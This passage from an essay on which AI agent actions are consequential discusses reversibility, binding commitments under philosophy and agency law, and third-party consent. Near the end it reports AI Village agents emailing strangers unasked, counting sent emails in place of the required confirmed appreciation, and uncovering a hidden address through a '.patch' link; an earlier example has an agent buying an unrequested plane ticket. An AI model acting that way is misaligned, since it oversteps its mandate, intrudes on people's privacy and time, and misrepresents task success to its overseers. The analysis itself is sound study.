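Patil and colleagues accept that an agent can't really reverse sending an email, so they limit the possible damage from such actions, for example by letting the agent read emails but not send them. But they count deleting a Slack message as undoing the send. Waghmare and Sufi would disagree if the message had gone to outsiders, since they class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. Deleting the message, as GoEX does, restores the channel and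 is useful when nobody has read the message yet, but anyone who has read it may still remember what it said.

#### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the principal can already restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. If an administrator has to restore a folder's access settings, an old record of who had access meets only the first condition.

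Their classification separates actions that meet all three conditions from those that allow only compensation, or not even that.

| Class | What recovery involves | Example | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing to recover | Reading from a database | Act |
| Restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | An ordinary Git commit | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further step, at a limited and known cost, that leaves an acceptable result | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
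| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | No recall and no adequate compensation | Delivering content to outsiders | Never act without authorisation |

Waghmare and Sufi applied these classes to 536 tools that agents can use. Their draft labels, written with help from AI, classed 115 of the 203 tools that change anything as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, including all 31 restorable ones, only two were labelled restorable, and 67 moved to a more serious class. Most of the new ratings were AI suggestions that Sufi approved in batches, so they are no more authoritative than the originals. But the differences show how much the labels depend on the definition of each class. One cause of disagreement was whether to assume that an outsider had seen the change,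 for instance because the software sends notifications automatically.

Many tools already come with simpler labels. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers label their tools as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes, and the results differed from their draft classifications for 118 of 481 tools. Some of these differences were unavoidable because the protocol's labels cannot show that an action allows compensation.

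### What undo systems can restore

Since 2025, researchers have built many systems that let language-model agents go back to an earlier point in a task. The systems differ mainly in how much of the world they also restore. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own state, meaning its context and what it has learned so far, from the state of the world. Software can always roll back the agent's state by deleting the later part of its context, but it can restore the world only in part, and how much depends on what the agent did.

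*ChronoMem* (2026) restores only the agent's memory and does not try to undo effects on outside services. It saves a snapshot of the whole memory after every change, and a user can ask in plain language to return to an earlier one. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its environment, and lets the agent keep information from the abandoned attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) likewise returns an agent to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. In STRATUS, a system that *POLAR* describes, a separate agent keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them if a group of actions has to stop.

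These systems work well when the agent's whole environment is a set of files and programs that the software controls. When the agent's actions also affect things outside that environment, restoring the agent alone can make matters worse. An agent restored to a point before it paid the restaurant's deposit has no memory of paying and may pay again. To prevent this, a system called ACRFence, cited by Waghmare and Sufi, records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what a restored agent may retry.

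Even on one computer, the same action can be reversible in one program and not in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved drafts and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored all the text in a plain box, but Safari showed an empty box. Drafts in a rich text editor, which allows formatting, disappeared in all three browsers. Drafts survived in all three if the web page saved the text after every change. An agent that knows only that it is closing a tab can't tell whether a draft in it will be recoverable.

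In one comparison, better undo saved users almost no questions. Waghmare and Sufi took 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and counted how often their policy would have stopped to ask. It would have stopped 1,904 times, or 1,903 if the software saved a copy of private files before the agent added to them. Few of the recorded actions were of this kind, and a copy of a file can't undo a message or a booking. Better undo would presumably save many more questions with a programming agent, which spends most of its time editing files.

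### The reversal window

Many actions are reversible only for a limited time. They are reversible in practice only if someone notices the mistake and finishes reversing the action before that time runs out.

Some actions can be undone only for a limited time, so whether a user can reverse them depends on how soon the user tries. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, a user who doesn't live in Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and by the time the user notices, it is too late for a refund. A user watching the agent could have got the refund, but for one who checked the account a week later, the ticket was effectively non-refundable. Similarly, a file that stays in the Trash for 30 days can't be restored from there if its owner first needs it after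 six weeks.

How long it takes to notice a mistake depends on how visible the agent's work is. Patil and colleagues point out that a user often sees only the final effect of a task, because the searches, database queries and other steps in between happen out of view. Further work may also build on a mistake before anyone finds it. A wrong figure in a budget takes seconds to correct on the day it is entered, but a month later it may appear in several reports. The error can still be reversed, but doing so takes much more work.

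*NaSh* (2025), a design for a command-line program operated by a language model, proposes that online services include in each response instructions for undoing the request and any deadline for doing so. A service that relied on others would pass on the earliest of their deadlines. For example, a travel service that booked a flight cancellable within 24 hours and a hotel cancellable within three days would report a 24-hour deadline for the whole trip. Some services might let a customer undo an action but not the charge, as when a company shuts down a rented server but still owes for the hours it ran.

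Agents don't yet routinely get deadlines like these, but developers can shorten the time it takes to notice what an agent has done. Shavit and colleagues recommend giving users a record of all the agent's actions. They add that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. The record gives little protection if users don't read it until after a purchase has become final.

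### Who does the undoing?

OpenAI's preference for changes that the agent can undo itself makes sense mainly because it saves the user time, which may be why they delegated the task. An agent that has rearranged 400 files can put them back in moments if it kept a list of where they came from, while the owner might need an afternoon.

Whether an agent can restore an earlier state depends on its access. Patil and colleagues note that software with full control of a file system or database can save and restore earlier states, but has less control over a service such as Gmail. They suggest that the agent's software could keep its own copy of an email before deleting it, which would make the deletion reversible but would also mean storing another copy of the user's correspondence.

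The agent also has to notice that something went wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* gives the agent a rollback tool and suggests using it when, for example, recent actions repeat without progress or contradict earlier findings. An agent that has misread "clean up my desktop" may see no such sign, because every deletion succeeded. The user would see the mistake at once but might not know how to recover the files. It helps if the agent leaves a record clear enough for the user to ask it to put everything back.

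Sometimes the agent isn't running when the problem appears. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that shuts down while arranging a five-person meeting, after sending only two invitations. They suggest setting up a small program before the first invitation goes out, which would tell anyone already invited that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not take place. This works like the compensation in a saga. Nobody can take the invitations back, but the recipients learn not to rely on them, even if the agent never restarts and the user is asleep.

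### Archiving instead of deleting

An agent can often replace an irreversible step with a reversible one that serves the same purpose. In the Model Spec's example, the agent archives promotional emails instead of deleting them. The inbox looks just as tidy, but the agent or the user can move archived messages back in seconds, usually with no deadline. Archiving has almost no downside for the user, and it protects them if the agent mistakes a train ticket for an advertisement.

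Instead of unsubscribing from newsletters, the agent could also filter them into a separate folder. This is reversible, and the user could still find any newsletter that turned out to matter.

A substitute still has to achieve what the user wanted, though. Archiving doesn't help someone whose mailbox is full. It can also do harm when the information is meant to be erased, as when a company has promised to delete a former employee's medical records. If an agent archived them without telling anyone, its action would be reversible, but the company would have broken its promise. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats reversibility as one consideration to balance against others, such as completing the task quickly and effectively.

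If there is no suitable substitute, the agent may be able to save the earlier state first. A backup makes an action reversible only if it was saved successfully and in full, so Waghmare and Sufi require the software to confirm that it has saved the file before the agent changes it. If the save fails, the action returns to its original class. In their tests without a working backup, the software treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it. Patil and colleagues also suggest that online services offer previews of a change before it takes effect. A preview gives the user a chance to find a mistake before the change is made, though it doesn't make the change easier to undo.

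### Is anything strictly reversible?

It is impossible to restore an earlier state exactly. Moving a file and moving it back takes time, uses electricity and leaves traces in the computer's logs. Someone may have looked for the file while it was missing. When Waghmare and Sufi tested undo commands by creating a certain kind of database table and then deleting it, the database kept an empty internal table that had not been there before. If "irreversible" covers everything that leaves a trace, it covers every action an agent can take, and the term can't be used to distinguish editing a file from sending an email.

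One reply is to leave such traces out of the definition. *Revisable by Design* excludes the time and computing an agent has used, on the grounds that they are sunk costs and don't affect whether it should roll back. That is right once the agent has acted, but an agent deciding whether to act hasn't used them yet and should take them into account.

It is better to treat reversibility as a matter of degree and count the steps needed to undo an action. Discounted reachability already does this. With γ at 0.99, a state two steps away has a reachability of about 0.98, so moving a file that takes two steps to put back is very nearly reversible, while pushing the box into the corner is not reversible at all. A rule for agents can work even if no action scores a perfect 1, as long as the scores are far enough apart to support different treatment, as they are for moving a file and emailing a client.

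Treating reversibility as a matter of degree still requires judgement about which differences matter. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more heavily than others, perhaps based on people's feedback, because people care far more about some losses than others. A changed timestamp doesn't matter on a holiday photo but could matter a great deal on a contract in a legal dispute. Disclosed information is also a harder case than a wasted minute, because its effect continues. Someone who has learned about a colleague's allergy will still know it, whatever the agent does afterwards.

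A highly reversible action can still do serious harm before anyone reverses it, so Waghmare and Sufi keep reversibility separate from severity. If an agent takes a clinic's booking system offline for an hour and then restores every record, a patient who needed an appointment that morning may still have gone without one.

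## What changes when an action binds the person the agent acts for?

Suppose a restaurant offers the manager's agent a private room for twelve at $40 a head. The agent could reply "Yes, please book it" or "Thanks, I'll check with her." Both replies go through the same email tool, and nobody can unsend either, but only the first commits the manager to the dinner.

Accepting the room is binding because it creates an obligation. Resigning from a job or telling a friend to forget a debt is also binding, because it gives up a right. Binding acts change what people owe one another, and hardly anything physical needs to happen. An agent that wiped the manager's laptop would do a lot of physical damage without changing her obligations. If the laptop held a report she had promised to a client, she would still owe it.

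### Acting by speaking

A few words can change what someone owes. In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people often speak in order to do something, and he called such utterances performatives. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, not describing one. The sentence is neither true nor false, but the bet fails if nobody takes it, just as a wedding at sea is void if the purser conducts it when only the captain may.

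Insincerity doesn't make a promise void, so someone who promises to pay without intending to has still promised. Austin argues that if promising were a private mental act, every cheat would have an excuse for breaking a promise. This helps when the speaker is an AI agent, because a seller can check whether the agent accepted an offer without settling whether it meant anything by it.

A performative doesn't need words. Austin notes that a person can place a bet by putting a coin in a machine, and an agent using a web browser can likewise commit the person it acts for by clicking a button.

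John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, later sorted the things people do by speaking into five classes. Here is how they might apply to the agent's emails about the dinner:

| Message | Searle's class | Effect on the manager |
|---|---|---|
| "The dinner is at seven on Thursday" | Representative: says how things are | No commitment to act |
| "Could you send the menu?" | Directive: tries to get someone to do something | No commitment to act |
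| "We'll pay for twelve even if fewer come" | Commissive: commits the speaker to do something | A new obligation |
| "Thank you for fitting us in" | Expressive: expresses a feeling | No commitment to act |
| "I'm cancelling Thursday's booking" | Declaration: makes something so by declaring it | Loses her right to the table |

Only the commissive and the declaration are binding, but the agent would send all five messages with the same tool. A developer who wanted checks only on binding acts would need software that examines the content of each message, because the tool's name doesn't show which messages are binding.

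Searle also uses an example from Elizabeth Anscombe to explain why mistakes in the classes need different remedies. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective writes down everything he takes. If the detective writes "bacon" when the man took pork chops, he can correct the word. But if the man was supposed to buy bacon and took pork chops, changing the shopping list won't help. A statement is like the detective's list, and a promise is like the shopper's. If the agent gives the restaurant the wrong surname, it can send the right one. If it promises twelve guests and only eight can come, the manager has to find four more people, pay for the empty seats or ask the restaurant to release her from the promise.

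### Where the obligation comes from

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained promises in terms of normative powers. His definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), describes these as abilities to change duties, rights or status by acts intended to change them, which people have because it is valuable for them to have them. Promising is valuable because it gives people more control over their lives. For example, a manager who can commit herself to a booking can arrange a dinner that no restaurant would otherwise hold a room for.

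Raz held that a promise produces its obligation "normatively" and not "causally". Pruss (2022), in *Normative powers*, suggests this could mean that making the promise is part of what it is to be obliged. The agent's email may cause the restaurant to turn away other diners, but the promise doesn't cause the obligation in the same way.

David Hume thought that creating an obligation just by willing it was as mysterious as transubstantiation, and many philosophers have looked for a plainer explanation. T. M. Scanlon argues that promises lead people to expect things, and that breaking a promise is wrong for much the same reason as misleading someone. If Scanlon is right, binding someone may not be separate from affecting other people, because a commitment would matter for what it does to the person relying on it.

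Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, argues that expectations can't fully explain why promises bind. Suppose an acquaintance will enjoy a party only if you stay away. You tell him that you would love to go, but your doctor says a vaccine will keep you in bed for two days. That may reassure him more than if you said you had decided not to go. Yet if the doctor turns out to be wrong, you are free to go, perhaps after warning him. If you had promised to stay away, a warning wouldn't be enough. His expectation was at least as strong without a promise, so something else must explain why only the promise obliges you to stay away.

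Owens thinks the explanation is authority. People want the right to decide some of what others do, as well as information about what others will do, and a promise gives them that right. Scanlon himself describes accepting an unreliable friend's promise of repayment to avoid humiliating him, without expecting him to pay. The friend still seems to owe the money, which a theory based on authority explains more easily than one based on expectations.

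### Who can undo a promise?

If a promise does transfer authority, it changes who can undo the agent's action. When the agent promises the restaurant twelve guests, the manager owes a duty to that restaurant and to nobody else. The restaurant can hold her to the duty or release her from it, for good reasons or bad. She can't release herself, because a promise she could drop whenever she liked would give the restaurant no say in what she does. Owens describes a person who is happy to offer a colleague a lift but won't promise one, because a promise would give the colleague "another little veto".

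Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, doubts that anything literally passes from one person to the other, but the argument here depends only on the fact that the restaurant can cancel the duty alone and the manager can't.

In one way, a promise is easier to undo than an ordinary email. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* points out that you can take back a promise, unlike a punch, if the person you made it to allows you to. The manager owes nothing once the restaurant says "don't worry about it", but a colleague can't unread a tactless email.

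Waghmare and Sufi's classification of agents' actions has a "hard to recover" class for cases in which someone else must help, but it doesn't distinguish between people who ought to help and people who are entitled to refuse. For example, it is an IT department's job to restore the manager's deleted file, but a restaurant is within its rights to hold her to her booking.

An agent can also make a promise that conflicts with one its principal has already made. Suppose the manager promises her daughter over breakfast that she will watch her school play on Thursday evening. The agent, which sees only her work calendar, then commits her to the restaurant for the same evening. No backup or activity log would have included the earlier promise. Owens argues that people can end up with conflicting obligations through no fault of their own, and that whichever promise they break, they wrong someone.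 The manager may be right to go to the play, but she would still owe the restaurant at least an apology.

### Free cancellation and unaccepted offers

It is less clear whether the agent binds the manager if it reserves a table that she can cancel for free. On Owens's account, someone who can change their mind just by giving notice hasn't given anyone authority over whether they turn up. The reservation is therefore at most a promise to come or cancel.

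That smaller promise can grow without anyone doing anything. If free cancellation ends at noon on Wednesday, the manager can release herself until then, and afterwards only the restaurant can release her. The agent acted once, days earlier, when the action committed her to very little. A check before the reservation may be unnecessary, but she needs a reminder before Wednesday noon. (A refundable order raises a similar issue, with the complication that the seller already has her money.)

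An action can be impossible to undo without binding anyone. Suppose the agent emails a photographer offering $300 for the evening, and the manager withdraws the offer before the photographer replies. Owens and many earlier writers hold that a promise is valid only if the other person accepts it, so the manager owes the photographer nothing. But the email is irreversible, because the photographer now knows what the manager was willing to pay.

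While the offer was open, though, the photographer could have bound the manager by accepting it, without any further action by the agent. If the manager wants to approve the commitment, she has to do so before the agent makes the offer, because there may be no later step to pause. The same is true of promised favours. Owens notes that people normally treat silence as acceptance of a promise, because a promise is usually a benefit. An agent that emails the team "drinks are on the manager" may have committed her before anyone answers.

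### When the principal never approved

So far, the agent has spoken for the manager and the commitment has been hers. But it isn't obvious why someone else's words should bind her, particularly if she didn't know about them. Owens holds that nobody can promise by accident, because promising requires intending to take on the obligation. In one of his examples, a man goes through a wedding ceremony believing that it is a rehearsal and that the bride is standing in for the woman he loves. He surely has no moral duty to give up the woman he meant to marry.

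The law of agency, which deals with people who act for others, is stricter on principals. It doesn't apply directly to AI agents, because a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense (Kleinberger, 2011). But three of its ideas about when one person's act should count as another's are useful for AI agents too.

#### Actual and apparent authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives a widely used summary of the American rules. An agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants it to act that way. If the manager asks for "somewhere nice, around $40 a head", an assistant who agrees to $42 probably has actual authority. That authority can end without a new instruction. If the assistant learns that half the team will be abroad that week, it should conclude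 that the manager no longer wants the room.

Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal and that belief can be traced to the principal's own words or conduct. Suppose the manager writes to the restaurant, "My assistant will settle the details", and privately tells the assistant to spend no more than $500. The assistant agrees to $700. The restaurant doesn't know about the limit and has no reason to suspect one, so the manager owes the full $700. A human assistant would have broken a duty to her by exceeding the limit, but that would not reduce what she owes the restaurant.

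Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) distinguishes actual authority, where the agent's reasonable belief matters, from apparent authority, where the third party's does. Apparent authority can therefore outlast actual authority. If the manager dismisses the assistant on Monday without telling the restaurant, the assistant may still be able to bind her on Tuesday.

Principals are protected because an assistant can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. The other party's belief in that authority has to come from something the principal did. If an AI agent wrote to a florist from an unfamiliar address and said it spoke for the manager, the manager could fairly say she had given the florist no reason to believe it. That would be harder to argue if she had let the agent use her own email account.

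Restrictions on an AI agent are usually private, like the manager's instruction, because a seller can't see the agent's budget or deadline. If a restriction fails to stop the agent from accepting an offer, the principal has no obvious way to rely on it against a seller who reasonably believed the agent was authorized to accept.

Raz, whom Owens cites on this point, accepted that courts may enforce accidental promises to make proof easier and prevent abuse, but thought the law then departs from morality. So the manager might have to pay the restaurant $700 even if she is right that she never promised it.

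#### Approving afterwards

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act later, which lawyers call ratification. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that a principal who ratifies an act becomes bound as if the agent had had actual authority all along. If the assistant orders flowers without permission and the manager likes them, she can ratify the order.

A principal can give authority in advance in terms broad enough to cover everything an agent does on the principal's behalf. Ratification, which approves an act afterwards, has to be more specific. The principal must know all the important facts and make clear which act they are approving. DeMott describes a case in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. A compensation fund paid the client the same amount, and the other side's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement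 by keeping the fund's money. The court held that this didn't clearly amount to ratification, because the client had signed nothing stating that taking the money would approve the lawyer's deal. By the same standard, a user who clicks "OK" under a notice that an agent has completed 14 tasks has hardly ratified a contract that was one of them.

Silence doesn't normally count as ratification either, but it can, depending on the circumstances. A manager who knows about the flowers, says nothing and puts them on the tables has probably approved the order.

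Ratification can be unfair to the other party. DeMott compares it to an option, because the principal can see how things turn out before deciding whether to ratify. If the price of flowers rises, the manager can keep the deal, and if it falls, she can disown it and buy elsewhere. Meanwhile the florist, who thinks the sale is settled, may have turned down other customers.

This is a problem for the proposal by Patil and colleagues that an agent could act first and let its user keep or undo the result. The user has that choice with a file, but has it with a commitment only if the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority, and even then at the florist's expense. If the agent had apparent authority, the manager was already bound, so her approval afterwards changes nothing.

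### Spending money and speaking for someone

Spending money and binding the principal don't always go together, though people often treat spending as the main example of a binding act. Every payment binds in the limited sense that it ends the principal's right to the money, but it may also leave the principal with fewer obligations than before, as when an agent settles an electricity bill that is already due. Some serious commitments cost nothing at the time, so a spending limit would not prevent them. An agent with no access to money could still agree that the manager will speak at a conference in March, or accept a confidentiality agreement in her name.

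An agent can speak in someone's name without committing them to anything. When it asks what time the restaurant opens, for example, it represents the manager but doesn't bind her. OpenAI's entry on representing the user to a third party would cover both this question and a signed contract. People can even announce a decision without making a promise. Owens gives the example of someone who says they have decided to join a demonstration, and that it makes sense to plan on their coming, but adds that they aren't promising.

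Statements that fall short of a promise still create some duties. If the agent tells the restaurant that about twelve people will probably come, the manager shouldn't let the restaurant rely on a careless guess, and she should warn it if the number drops. On Owens's account, people can take on such duties without meaning to, and can avoid them only by weakening or withdrawing what they said. These duties require the manager to be honest and careful and to warn promptly, but not to produce twelve guests.

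It can be hard to tell whether a statement is a promise. "I will take you home" is a promise in some conversations and only a statement of plans in others. Owens discusses a man who, while selling a house, mentions to the buyers that he intends to build himself a home on the empty plot next door. Years later he sells the plot to someone who builds a petrol station. He may not have broken a promise, but the buyers might well insist that he made one. Statements of fact can also commit a seller. A homeowner who assures a buyer that the house isn't sinking may be guaranteeing it, and under English law may have to pay if it sinks. An agent selling the manager's house could easily give the same assurance while answering a routine question.

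The agent can avoid much of this by choosing its words carefully. It can collect prices, ask whether the restaurant will hold the room until tomorrow, and say that the manager will make the final decision. It can then negotiate without a check until it is ready to accept an offer.

### Is binding the property that matters?

The best argument for treating binding as the key property is that people should control their own obligations. Owens distinguishes an interest in good decisions from an interest in having the right to make them. The manager might believe that her agent picks better restaurants and negotiates better prices than she does, and still want to decide for herself whether to commit her Thursday evening. This reason for checking with her would remain even if the agent never made a bad deal, whereas the need to catch mistakes would weaken as agents improved.

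By this argument, the agent needs the manager's permission to bind her, but she could give it in advance, just as a user might let an agent spend up to $4,000 on a trip to London. Delegating her authority is a way of using it, so the agent doesn't have to stop before every commitment. If promising is valuable because it gives people more control over their lives, an agent that makes commitments within limits she chose may increase that control.

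A commitment can also be binding but matter very little. "I'll get back to you tomorrow" is a promise, and accepting a calendar invitation may be one too. Owens observes that some genuine obligations are trivial, and that an obligation's weight depends on the interests it protects. An agent that paused before every commitment would be exhausting to use, so a workable rule would need a threshold, based on something like cost or duration.

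The more serious objection is that many harmful actions, such as erasing the only copy of the manager's budget, bind nobody. A defender could reply that the deletion also takes a decision away from her, since the budget was hers to keep or discard. But that reply extends the idea from control over obligations to control over anything she might care about, including the font of the invitation, so the idea would no longer separate consequential actions from routine ones.

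Hurtful messages are even harder to account for in terms of commitments. Suppose the agent tells one of the new hires that the team would have preferred a smaller dinner without her. The message doesn't commit the manager to anything new, though she may now owe an apology. The manager may even have asked the agent to send it. The new hire has the strongest reason to object, but checking with the manager protects only the manager's control over her own obligations.

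## What changes when an action affects people who never agreed to it?

The manager can approve the message about the smaller dinner, but the new hire has to read it. This is the simplest argument for judging an action by whether it affects third parties. People may take risks with their own files and money, and an agent can ask whether they want to, but they can't accept the same risks for someone else.

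### Consent covers only the person who gives it

The same difference matters in the philosophy of criminal law. Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, counts an act as a harm that the state might forbid only if it sets back someone's interests and violates that person's rights. A setback the person agreed to violates no right. Feinberg relies on a legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, which he renders as "one cannot be wronged by that to which one consents".

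If the manager has her agent delete her old budgets and later misses them, she is worse off but nobody has wronged her, whereas having it delete a colleague's budgets would wrong the colleague, however carefully she thought about it first.

Consent also has to be voluntary enough. *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (2011) words the principle as covering only conduct to which a person has "fully consented", and users often give agents something less. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that Feinberg asks whether a choice was voluntary enough, and sets a higher standard when the possible harm is larger or harder to reverse. A choice based on a factual mistake is not fully voluntary. An agent therefore has good reason to confirm before deleting even the user's own files, because "clean up my desktop" is weak evidence that the user has agreed to lose them.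 If the manager knows which files will be deleted and still agrees, her consent is enough for her own files, but it cannot replace her colleague's consent, however well informed she is.

Arneson doubts that consent should always be decisive, even for harm to oneself. He thinks it would be fanatical to rule out a very slight interference that would save someone from an enormous loss. But he points out that stopping someone to protect other people isn't paternalism. An agent therefore needs an unusually strong reason to refuse to delete the manager's own budgets, because it would be overriding her judgement about her own good. It doesn't need such a strong reason to refuse to delete her colleague's, because it would be protecting someone else.

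By this argument, the relevant distinction is between people who have agreed to an effect and people who haven't, not between the manager and everyone else. A booking does the restaurant no wrong, because the restaurant wants bookings.

### Information and the setting it came from

Many of an agent's effects on other people come from moving information about them. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argues in *Privacy in Context* (2010) that privacy depends on whether information flows as people expect for the setting in which they shared it, not on whether it is secret or even under their control. She calls this contextual integrity. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is passed on.

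Suppose a colleague tells the manager about a nut allergy so the manager can order safe food. If the manager's agent tells the restaurant, the information reaches a new recipient but serves the purpose the colleague intended. If the agent copies the allergy onto the team's public page, it reaches new recipients and shares the information on terms the colleague didn't agree to. Passing it to the colleague's insurer would be worse, even though only one company would see it. The manager has lawful access to the spreadsheet in all three cases.

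Consent is only one of the terms on which people can share information. Nobody asked the colleague before telling the restaurant, and nobody needed to. Nissenbaum's theory is therefore more useful to an agent than asking only whether the person agreed, because an agent using that test alone would reject the call to the restaurant as well as the public post.

Nissenbaum also rejects the idea that public information is free to use for any purpose. A programmer's email address may appear beside their code so that others know who wrote it, but that doesn't permit someone to add it to a mailing list. The theory is less helpful where people have no settled expectations, and few people have them about messages from AI agents. Nissenbaum allows for new practices if they serve the purposes of a setting better than the old ones did, but someone still has to judge whether they do.

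### What the principal's approval adds

If the manager approves the public post, her colleagues still haven't agreed to it, but her approval may protect them. She knows things the agent can't find in her files, such as that one of the new hires has told only her about an allergy. She may also notice that the agent has attached the whole guest list instead of the menu.

Approval also means that a person chose to send the message. If it upsets a colleague, that person can explain why they sent it and may be embarrassed enough to do better next time. The manager might have been responsible anyway, since she set the agent running, but it is easier to hold her responsible for a message she read than for one she didn't know existed.

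How well a confirmation protects other people depends on whether the manager cares about them. She would catch a wrong date because it would spoil her own dinner, but she has less reason to catch a remark that hurts only the new hire. Confirmation works best against mistakes and does very little to prevent deliberate harm, because someone who wants to send a cruel message will approve it.

Sometimes the agent can get the missing consent or avoid needing it. It could ask the colleague whether it may give the restaurant her name, or tell the restaurant only that one guest can't eat nuts. Neither requires a decision from the manager. Leaving out the name is usually better, because then the agent doesn't have to ask the colleague either.

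### But people write to strangers all the time

A lack of consent doesn't by itself make an action consequential. If it did, almost every first contact between two people would count as consequential. People apply for jobs, complain to companies, write to politicians and tell neighbours their car lights are on, usually without getting permission first. They couldn't always get it, because asking a stranger for permission already involves contacting them.

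This objection seems right as far as it goes, so the argument from consent is incomplete. One way to supplement it is to consider what people can reasonably expect. A company that publishes a complaints address has invited complaints, and someone who maintains public software has accepted that strangers will report faults in it, but neither has invited every possible message.

Harm also varies in size. Feinberg adopts the legal rule that very minor harms don't count, and he proposes a balancing test for conduct that is merely unpleasant. The test considers how strong and lasting the annoyance is, whether most people would feel it, how easily they could avoid it, and whether they accepted the risk. It weighs these against how much the conduct matters to the person doing it and to society, whether another time or place would have bothered people less, and whether it was done out of spite. A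 single polite email will almost always pass this test. Feinberg was writing about what the state may punish, so a developer could reasonably ask an agent to pause over effects far too small to justify a law.

Judging each action separately can miss the harm that many actions do together. Suppose a thousand agents each send a programmer one friendly note a year, and each note takes 30 seconds to read and delete. The programmer loses more than eight hours, though each sender did only what a considerate person might do. Feinberg discusses accumulative harms of this kind, in which contributions that seem harmless add up, and looks for rules between a blanket ban and blanket permission. Writing to a stranger takes a person time, which limits how many notes people send, but an agent can write another with almost no effort. Requiring someone to approve each note would restore some of that effort,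 but each of the thousand principals would still see only their own friendly note.

It may also matter whether a person decided to send the message. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, argues that a human should still be the one to decide whether to take up a stranger's time. This claim is stronger than the others because it would apply even to one short, accurate and well-meant email.

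### What developers say about people outside the conversation

Anthropic's constitution for Claude uses the term "non-principals" for people Claude deals with but doesn't act for. Claude doesn't have to follow their instructions, but it should treat them with decency and care, and it must not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. An agent negotiating with the restaurant could therefore keep the manager's budget private, but it couldn't invent a cheaper offer from the restaurant next door.

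Under the constitution, Claude should also consider whether the risk of a possible harm falls only on people who have consented to it. If a legal activity endangers only the person asking for help, Claude should generally respect that person's choice. This is close to Feinberg's position, though Anthropic makes consent one factor among several.

OpenAI says less about third parties. Besides advising the model to disrupt non-users as little as possible, the October 2025 Model Spec tells it to consider the plausible preferences of third parties, as well as those of users, developers and OpenAI, when it interprets an instruction. It also warns against sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person, which social media may then amplify. One of OpenAI's overall aims is to prevent serious harm "to users or others", but OpenAI explains that its overall aims are not goals for the model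 to pursue on its own.

In practice, both companies rely heavily on the user's approval, because the user is the only person the agent can easily ask. Neither suggests that this approval counts as consent from anyone else.

### Thank-you emails from AI Village

In December 2025 AI agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers, teachers and others who hadn't asked for them. The agents were part of AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, in which models with their own computers and email accounts work towards a shared goal and the public can watch. On December 22 an organiser told the ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could that week. The organiser added in the kickoff message, preserved in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), that an act would count only if the recipient confirmed they appreciated it.

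So the organisers had authorised kindness to strangers in general, but nobody approved the recipients or the wording. The requirement for confirmation could have worked as a kind of late consent. Instead, the agents checked that each email had been sent, by looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and counting the messages in the Sent folder. GPT-5.2 told one educational charity that no reply was needed, which made the charity unlikely to confirm anything. According to a summary Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for AI Digest, the tally had reached 157 acts by Christmas Day, with one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business.

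That day Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Willison reconstructed the steps from the project's logs. The agent found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the link for one of his code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Adding ".patch" reveals addresses that profiles may hide. About six minutes later, the agent had sent him six paragraphs thanking him for his work. The email identified its sender as an AI system.

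Pike wrote that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. He objected to companies damaging the planet and society and then having their machines thank him for simpler software. Feinberg distinguishes outrage at conduct people think is wrong whoever it affects from a complaint that someone has wronged them personally. Much of Pike's anger seems to be of the first kind, and he might have felt it on hearing that somebody else had received the email. Other complaints were narrower. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied "Stop." The programmer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people isn't kindness and asked them to confirm that they had discussed it.

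The recipients could delete the emails but couldn't get back the time they had spent on them. The organisers could only try to prevent more unwanted contact. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, then extended the ban to comments and proposed code changes on GitHub. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but said the reaction was worse than the organisers had expected and that they should probably have acted sooner. They had had some warning, because Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in an earlier two-week period. Most of those emails contained errors, though the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

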